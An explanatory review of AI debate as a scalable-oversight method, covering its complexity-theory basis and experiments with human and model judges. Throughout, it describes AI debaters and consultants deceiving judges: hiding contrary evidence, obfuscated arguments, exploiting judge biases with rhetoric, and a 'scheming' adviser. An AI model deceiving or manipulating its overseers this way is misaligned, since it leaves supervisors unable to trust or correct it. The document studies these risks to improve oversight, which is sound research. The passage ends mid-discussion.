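# AI debate experiments and whether the judge must be human

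## The debate proposal and what its theory requires of a judge

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do, or reasons less well, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and intended the judge to be a person. Most experiments since then have used a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, as the judge. How much this substitution matters depends on what the judge is meant to do.

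The proposal grew out of the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they prefer. Usually a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences from a limited sample and then scores far more answers than people could read. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model, rather than a person, provides the ratings.

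Training that relies on a rater is only as good as the rater's ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of a model that drafts laws or contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Every passage has to be right, but no developer can pay lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example. The search for ways around this problem is called scalable oversight, or "amplified oversight" at Google DeepMind. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes two aims of this research: a training method that extends or replaces RLHF, and a check that catches a model's falsehoods while it is in use. The 2018 debate proposal is a method of the first kind.

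### The game and its premise

The game of Irving and colleagues runs like this:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads everything and decides which agent won.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

The two agents can be copies of one model playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, the user can stop after the second step and take the answer. The judge's verdicts still matter because the model that gives the answer learned from them.

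*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) follows a dispute as it narrows to a point the judge can check. A model that is learning to write software submits a large change to a program. One debater wrote the change and the other reviews it. The reviewer objects that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function step by step and defends the value. The reviewer picks out one step, a call to a library of existing code, and says the library does something else. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that it describes a different version from the one on the production machines. The judge can look up which version is installed and settle the dispute quickly, without understanding the whole change.

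One small fact can settle the whole dispute because each side has an incentive to choose its best line of argument, and a side with a stronger objection would have used it. The judge must therefore rule against a debater who has a single point refuted, even if that debater also made another point the judge found moving. This rule is unnatural, and Irving and colleagues expected human judges to find it hard to follow.

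"AI safety via debate" bases the scheme on its central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical claim, true in some settings and perhaps false in others. If it is true, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, but if it is false, training rewards good liars.

### A first test, with a machine as judge

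The 2018 paper reports one quantitative experiment, which used a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge initially saw none of it. One debater named the true digit and the other named a false one. They then took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in all, and could choose which pixels to show but not lie about them. The judge picked whichever of the two digits the visible pixels favoured. When the pixels were chosen at random instead, the judge named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four pixels and 59.4% from six. When the debaters chose them, the truthful debater won 85.2% of the time with four pixels and 88.9% with six.

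Some of that jump comes from the format, because the judge chose among ten digits when shown random pixels but between only two in the debate (although the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to work). In a harder variant, the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, and any wrong guess among the ten counted as a win for lying. The truthful side then won 59.7% and 74.4% of the time, which is still better than the results with random pixels, but by much less.

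When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were fairly scattered. In debates, the lies that fooled it clustered on 8 and 9, such as a 5 passed off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so nobody could show a blank where an 8 would have a stroke. Even so, the debaters had found this judge's weaknesses by searching for winning moves.

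The judge in the first measured result on debate was a small neural network. The experimenters had trained it beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels, and they kept it fixed while the debaters played. People also played an informal version with a photograph of a cat or a dog, in which each debater revealed one pixel. The paper describes lying in this version as extremely difficult but gives no figures.

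Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also proposed training models to predict people's verdicts and having these models judge most debates in real training. A predictor need not be as capable as the debaters, provided that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Researchers can check how far its verdicts differ from people's by showing both the same debates, and it is right to the extent that they agree. An off-the-shelf language model that gives its own opinion, by contrast, has not been trained to predict anyone's verdicts on debates.

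Agents much abler than their judges were hard to find, so the digit game in the 2018 paper used debaters that knew more than the judge instead of debaters that reasoned better. Later experimenters have done the same, now mostly by giving the debaters a text that the judge cannot read, a set-up known as information asymmetry. They also need baselines to compare debate with. The direct-answer baseline is the judge's accuracy without help. In consultancy, a single adviser tries to convince the judge and has to defend the wrong answer half the time. If debate does no better than consultancy, the second debater has added nothing. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for whichever answer it prefers.

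### How far a weak judge can reach

The case for expecting much from a weak judge comes from complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by the resources it takes to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means roughly that its workload stays manageable as questions get longer. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class named P. If somebody hands it a proposed solution to check, it gets as far as NP, much as a person who could never finish a hard sudoku can check a finished one. A second agent who may reply to the first extends the reach again, and so does every further round. In symbols, the first agent wins on question q if

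∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

The first debater can force a win if it has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent answers, it has a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge H reads the whole exchange and rules in its favor. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, even if solving them takes an astronomically long time.

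A debate over how many primes there are below about a trillion shows how this works. Alice, the first debater, states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half is also false, and Bob, her opponent, identifies a half with a false figure. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about forty rounds a single number remains, and the judge only has to check a few sums and test whether that number is prime.

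Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy. In the theorem, the judge makes no mistakes on the last small question and the debaters play perfectly. They expected real judges to need some threshold level of ability, above which only the debaters' strength would limit what debate can achieve. They left open whether people meet that threshold, since people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

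### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime game Bob always knows which half is false, but real debaters may not. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems between people, with human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error so hard to locate that neither side could find it, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

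Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians know to be composite although nobody has published its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but reliably identifying which one would amount to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worried more about the physics arguments, because the honest and dishonest ones looked alike. In both cases, the judge sees a long chain of steps. One debater says a flaw is unlikely, and the other says there must be one somewhere. Any step the judge inspects is correct in the honest chain and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

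For the honest side to win on the small claims at the bottom of its chains, the judge also often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. A more precise judge might manage that, but no judge, human or machine, can rule on a flaw that neither debater can point to.

In the 2018 theory, the honest side's effort had no limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in the 2024 paper with doubly-efficient debate. In its basic form, one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other claims that one step is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the problem takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, only slightly more than solving the problem takes, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The verifier (their word for the rules that decide the debate) requires human judgement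 a fixed number of times, however large T grows.

But the reasoning must exist in steps a person could check, and the debater must write them all out. A companion essay, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, discusses a model that has learned a quick way to reach an answer, where the human-readable version of that method would be as long as the model's entire training data. The debaters could write less by expanding steps only when challenged, as in the prime game, but that would make obfuscated arguments possible again.

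These proofs model human judgement as an oracle, which answers a question yes or no without revealing how it reached the answer. Because people disagree, a more realistic version treats each answer as coming from a randomly chosen person. In the paper's example, a model reviewing studies of caffeine and learning predicts that three quarters of raters would find a certain study flawed. If the opponent disputes this, the judge polls raters, and the model wins if the actual share is close enough to its prediction.

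Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long computation, so the theorem adds a stability condition. A computation is K-Lipschitz if shifting the oracle's probability of answering yes by at most δ on every question shifts the probability of a final yes by less than K times δ. The average of a survey is stable because a few wrong replies barely change it, while a single wrong reply changes whether the number of yes replies is odd or even. The number of judgements needed grows with K², so the method saves effort only when K is well below the square root of T.

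A fixed number of judgements can still be large. With K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol require about twenty million sampled replies for one disputed step. The proof concerns rates of growth, and a tighter analysis would presumably cut that figure a great deal. If the number stayed anywhere near that high, though, the replies would not come from people.

### Later protocols

Brown-Cohen and Irving announced prover-estimator debate in June 2025 in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. The protocol aims to prevent obfuscation while still allowing claims to be broken down on demand. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability without having to identify which is false. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A prover who has hidden an error too deep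 to find it again cannot tell which estimate is wrong, and so on average gains nothing.

An honest prover needs a stable argument, one that small changes in the probabilities do not overturn. Where no such argument exists, the protocol rejects true claims but still gives the prover no reason to lie. The July 2026 revision by Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the first version's definition of stability. Beth Barnes, in a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, was impressed by the formal work but did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

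Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. For everything that debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so an input of length one million requires around 20 bits. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it may not hold for real debaters. If it does, it would weaken the argument that human judges cost too much.

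The newest protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), makes honesty each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average, and under a weaker notion of equilibrium. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better while human judgement remains a black box. Going further in the way classical proofs do would require reading the code that implements human judgement, which they consider implausible. A model judge does have code, and its developer can read its weights, but it is unknown whether a proof could use them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the language model judge among their open problems, describing it as an opaque system whose structure the debaters cannot exploit.

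### Who answers the small questions

The protocols built for realistic debaters all need arguments that tolerate a little error, and so does a rival approach. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able debaters, one of them truthful, and that both conditions may fail. Their approach uses no second debater, and one of their main results covers computations whose outcome stays the same when a small share of the judgements is wrong.

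Systematic error, which always goes in the same direction, is a harder problem. A commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Irving replied that with such a bias, even a full check of every branch can give a wrong answer, so the problem can arise before the debate protocol is applied. He called systematic error a big issue, but thought some protocols might withstand some kinds of it.

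The theory therefore needs a judge that is reliable on narrow questions, including the ones a dishonest debater would steer towards. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee this, as the 8s and 9s showed. The proofs don't require the judge to be a person. In the 2018 theorem it can be any polynomial-time algorithm, and in the later ones the oracle is a function from questions to answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. That argument needs "(simulated) human inputs" that reward correct answers reliably enough.

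In their 2024 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately without asking anyone, but they still have the verifier question real raters, because they want a model whose decisions actual humans would agree with. The proof doesn't depend on this reason. The theorems guarantee the answer that unlimited questioning of the oracle would have produced, which is what people would endorse after very long reflection if people act as the oracle. The proof still holds if a model takes their place, but the answer is then what the model would endorse.

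Whether the judge must be human is therefore three separate questions. The first is whether a model can replace people in research on debate, where it is useful only if it makes the kinds of mistakes people make. The second is whether a model can supply the reward in training, where the debaters have many chances to discover how to mislead it. The third is whether a model can be the final authority on what counts as a good answer. Accuracy scores cannot settle the third question, because someone has to say which answers are right before anyone can compute a score.

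## Experiments in which people judge

The theory requires a judge who can answer small questions reliably. Whether people can do that is a psychological question, and Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers should settle it by experiment. They described debate as an amplifier. A judge who has a bias but drops it once somebody points it out should reach better answers through debate than alone. A judge who welcomes anything that fits the bias may reach worse ones, because the debaters will learn to make arguments that fit it. Irving and Askell suspected that the threshold of ability from the 2018 proposal separates the two cases.

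Language models in 2019 could not argue well enough to take part, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as both debaters and the judge. The experimenter has to know the right answer, the judge must not know it, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The debaters must also be practised, since honest debaters might beat amateur liars but lose to skilled ones. In one of their informal trials, two debaters argued about theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater did not notice. In the next trial, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout.

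### Two null results

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, and to attach short extracts from the story. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. The workers saw the story alone, with the extracts, or with the extracts and the arguments. They did best with the extracts and no arguments. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey mistrusted the arguments.

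The opposing writers had worked independently, so neither side had rebutted the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. The judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts alone, and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. The remainder includes abstentions. When the experimenters changed the incentives so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either set of incentives.

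These judges had little left to learn from a debate, though, because they could skim the story and had extracts that somebody had already picked out as relevant to each answer.

### Hidden stories

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away altogether. The judge saw a QuALITY question, two possible answers, and whatever the debaters chose to write or quote. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, among them twelve members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for more. The judge's score was

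log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. The first term rewards judges for stating their real confidence, and the second charges them for time. A judge who stops at once with the odds at 50–50 scores −1.

Judges were right in 84% of the debates between people and in 74% of the consultancies with a human consultant (p = .04, so a gap this large would turn up about once in 25 experiments if the format made no difference). The average score was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy, which is lower than a judge would have scored by immediately answering 50–50.

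The evidence for a ten-point gap between debate and consultancy is fairly weak. It comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, many of them about the same stories, but the main test treats them all as independent. Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, so the two sets differ in more than format. They ran partial checks for these problems.

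When GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, replaced the human debaters and consultants, the gap disappeared. Human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's weakness in both roles. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted was repeated from its earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people, and judges rated it much worse at engaging with its opponent's points.

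GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges as a consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. An opponent can't add much when the judge already recognizes that the consultant is lying. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may partly explain why it deceived so poorly, and that a better prompt might have made it more skillful.

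In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence in the story, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing their mind. Michael and colleagues therefore expect more skilful debaters to make debate more accurate and more skilful consultants to make consultancy less accurate. They concede that a stronger dishonest debater might find a winning strategy that their students missed.

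They also dropped the 2018 proposal's requirement that judges rule against any debater with a refuted point, because their honest debaters sometimes made mistakes. Judges only had to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct, but most still turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie.

### Debaters selected for persuasiveness

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again hid the stories from the judges, but used only language models as debaters. Each debate had three rounds. Debaters could write 150 words per round and consultants 300, so that judges read about the same amount in both formats. Software marked the quotations that exactly matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

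To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 32 versions of each argument (16 in the main test). A second model, which like the judge could not see the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Having a model criticise and revise the arguments helped less. Neither method used information about which answer was right.

They measured persuasiveness with a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of this selection and revision. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, judged the matches. Khan and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, under which a debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

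1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Equal ratings mean even odds, and a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time.

In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Khan and colleagues had chosen these judges from 30 recruits, without using the correct answers, because they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well. GPT-4-Turbo judged the same questions.

| Help for the judge | Human judges' accuracy | GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy |
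|---|---|---|
| None (direct-answer baseline) | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read a finished transcript (p = .001) and when they could question the debaters or the consultant (p = .048). Asking questions did not make debates easier to judge. Combining several people's verdicts on the same question improved accuracy, and six verdicts weighted by confidence raised it to as much as 98% in debate.

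People chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues read all 161 errors and allowed each to have several causes. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support that answer and left out those that refuted it. The judge could not tell whether the consultant was hiding contrary evidence or whether none existed. In 67% of the debate errors, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, and in 26% it had not answered its opponent properly. The judge's inattention contributed to 25%. Better debaters would therefore have prevented more of the debate errors than better judges would have.

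#### Why persuasiveness helped

In debate, selecting arguments for persuasiveness helped the truthful side more than the lying side. Every debater did better when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with the debater's overall rating. When two copies of the same model debated each other, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as judge also rose with the debating model's rating.

The quotations seem to explain much of this. Higher-rated debaters used more verified quotations, and a story usually contains more text that supports the correct answer. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues gave it only the arguments, and rose well above its original level when they gave it only the quotations. This suggests that the arguments had, on balance, been helping the debater who was wrong.

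In consultancy, more persuasive models made judges less accurate. Chat models already argued well for right answers, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improved their defence of wrong ones, and the consultant had no opponent to quote what it left out. Khan and colleagues expect debate to lose its advantage if judges cannot verify evidence, because a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct.

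#### Where people and model judges differed

The ratings came from model judges and only partly matched the results with people. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters, rated 79 and −60, on human judges. Both led to lower accuracy than the strongest debater, as the ratings predicted, but people did about equally well with the two despite the 139-point gap. The researchers take this as a sign that different things persuade people and models.

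Human and model judges also made different mistakes. People judging debates were less confident than their accuracy justified, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. The model judges favoured longer arguments and sometimes believed quotations that the tool had not verified. They could also change their verdict when the two answers swapped places, although GPT-4-Turbo was no worse than people in this respect.

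Khan and colleagues also tried to improve a weaker model judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, by training it on transcripts of Michael and colleagues' debates. Its accuracy rose when they trained it to give the correct answer, and fell when they trained it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.

### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Both positive results compare debate with consultancy, where always believing the adviser is no better than chance. An ordinary assistant, by contrast, gives its best answer, so a user who always accepts its answers will be right as often as it is. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo chose the correct answer 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. Anyone who accepted all of those answers would have outscored the people who judged debates.

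In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed open consultancy as an alternative, provided that training has made the adviser's answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Such an adviser will pick whichever answer it can defend best. If the truth is usually easier to defend, that answer will usually be the truth, even if the adviser would otherwise deceive.

Akbir Khan, who led the persuasiveness experiments, argued that this would be less robust against a scheming adviser. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who heard only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge sees both and can choose only one. The objection applies when lies are about as convincing as the truth to someone who hears only one side, which probably varies a lot between subjects.

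*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people against the more demanding baseline. In its first study, 192 participants each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. All of them could question a language model, and half first read arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. Those who read the arguments reached 73% accuracy and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone reached 75% when asked directly. The arguments did help on the questions that the model had got wrong, although this comparison was not part of the planned analysis.

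The second study tested research suggestions from GPT-4, without any debate. It gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, along with GPT-4 answers that were right 75% of the time, and asked them to research each question online for about 20 minutes. Half the freelancers also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. A separate group of ten people who worked with no AI help also reached 73%.

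After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It could also affect debate, because a judge who knows or guesses which answer the model would give does not start out neutral. The judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues nearly always started out neutral, because they had no prior opinions about the plots of obscure science fiction stories. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model as the adviser in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

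The argument for ordinary consultancy is that a supervisor has to plan for an adviser that misleads. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model misleads its raters on just the questions they cannot check. Assigning the adviser the wrong answer half the time makes such failures common enough to study. Averaging over a mostly honest adviser's answers can hide them, and in Recchia and colleagues' first study, seeing both sides did help where the model was wrong.

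Comparing debate with open consultancy shows whether debate improves on asking today's models and believing them. Nobody had shown that it does for human judges. The comparison with ordinary consultancy shows how much an opponent protects the judge from a bad adviser, and here the evidence favours debate, at least for questions about texts that the debaters can quote.

### Rhetoric aimed at the judge

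*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment that, unlike the earlier ones, had debaters deliberately exploit human biases. Language models argued over two suspects, one guilty and one innocent, in each of four detective stories with known solutions. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four rhetorical techniques, each aimed at a known weakness in human judgement. The techniques mainly changed how a side presented its case, and were applied to the truthful side in some debates and the false side in others. Including the unaltered versions, there were 68 debates. Each of 369 participants read one and judged which suspect was guilty.

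The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). People chose a side about 17 points more often when it used a technique than when its opponent did, and the 8.6-point figure is half that difference. Separate estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant.

Two features of the design probably make the effect look larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. First, Liu and colleagues tested the debates on six language models before showing them to people. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and moved none away, and otherwise generated a new one. This is a reasonable imitation of the danger, because training against a judge would also select for whatever works, but it does not show how often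 such rhetoric would arise without selection. Second, and more important for debate in particular, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged. Debate is supposed to protect the judge by letting the opponent point out such tricks, and here the opponent had no chance to do so.

Pointing out the manipulation might help. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, but only 30% of participants identified it. However, people may be better at spotting manipulation in an argument they already find unconvincing.

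The judges also did badly for reasons unrelated to the techniques. Overall, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke first may have been easier. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest.

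## Experiments that put models in the judge's place

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for experiments without human judges. The Google DeepMind team had a strong model debate in front of weaker ones that stood in for people, and made about five million calls to the models. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Newer models have long since overtaken all four, so their exact scores are out of date. The design is still useful because it separates the effects of a judge's lack of information from those of its lack of ability.

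### Hidden information and missing ability

The nine tasks, each with 128 two-choice questions, are of three types. In the extractive tasks, the debaters can read an article that the judge cannot, as in the earlier experiments with science fiction stories. In the closed tasks, which include mathematics, logic and science, the debaters and the judge see the same question, and the debaters' only advantage is that they are more capable. The multimodal task adds an image, which the judge also sees.

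Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in every family of tasks. On extractive tasks, debate also beat the direct-answer baseline for every judge except Gemma 7B, although judges did better when they could read the article themselves. On closed tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little (p = .037) and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, while Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 were less accurate with debate. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger model to learn from.

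Debate's clearest successes therefore depended on withholding information from the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the same observation about most positive findings on debate and calls the withheld information an artificial barrier. Someone supervising a coding model can usually read the program but has difficulty telling whether it is correct.

Kenton and colleagues also examined open consultancy and a matching protocol, open debate, in which one debater argues for its preferred answer and the other has to oppose it. They sorted their existing transcripts by the answer Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. Judges tended to accept an open consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made them much better at spotting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Since Gemini Pro 1.5 preferred the right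 answer in 71% to 88% of cases, depending on the task family, overall accuracy was no higher in open debate than in open consultancy, and on extractive tasks it was lower. Open debate may still be worth using in training, where every wrong answer the judge accepts teaches the model to repeat it.

The judges did not benefit from several changes that should have helped them. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference, and telling judges to reason step by step before deciding tended to lower their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the usual training of chat models favours answering questions directly and gives them little practice at weighing two sides.

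### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see everything. In their debates, a proposer solves a problem and defends its solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a view it does not hold. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic. They used problems whose solutions software could check: 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

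When most solutions are correct, a judge can look accurate by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore measured macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for the verdict "incorrect". Each is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of those verdicts that are right, and R is the share of the solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. A judge who never rejects anything scores zero on the "incorrect" half.

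| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
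| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when shown only the solution, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by tracing the critic's counterexample through the program. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. The smaller gpt-oss model mostly stopped checking once it had a critic's response, and summarised the disagreement as if it were testimony. Because the two conditions held or failed together, and there were only five pairings, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough without the other.

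Elasky and colleagues then gave the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts to a judge as able as the debaters. Debate's lead over open consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge scored much higher than the original without a critic but hardly any higher with one. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also cut the lead, to 7.3 points, mostly by raising its score without a critic. In this pairing, the critic seems to have raised scores only to a level that a better judge could nearly reach without one.

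Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the pairings where debate helped, a judge that saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as after the full exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. This fits poorly with the theory, in which the exchange narrows a dispute to something the judge can check. Programming tasks may not need that narrowing, since one failing input is enough to refute a program. Elasky and colleagues also tested only verdicts. In training, the prospect of a rebuttal might change what critics learn to say.

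### People and models on the same questions

Neither of these experiments included human judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both human and model judges on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. They recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views of the pandemic. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued both sides and could cite sources that the judge could not read. Over 448 debates, people's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, with almost the same gain in both groups. Over 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

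The ten-point gap between the two formats probably overstates the advantage of debate. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies with 68 judges, then picked 51 of them for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The rise within the debates is better evidence, since it compares the same judges before and after debating begins.

When GPT-4o judged the debates, its accuracy was 69.8%, about the same as that of the human judges. Accuracy rose to 77.3% when the researchers told it to judge as a particular participant, with that person's age, education, politics and opinions about COVID-19, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona. It is unclear why the personas helped, since about half of them held sceptical views. GPT-4o was judging copies of itself, so the experiment did not test whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model.

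In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. The judge picked one of two statements, read a three-round debate about them, and picked again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides. Each person judged once, while each model gave about 198 verdicts, on roughly 100 questions with the arguments in both orders.

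Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028) among the 92 people who read a debate. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although they became much more confident. The larger models were far more accurate at the start. The counts in the last two columns below were calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues published.

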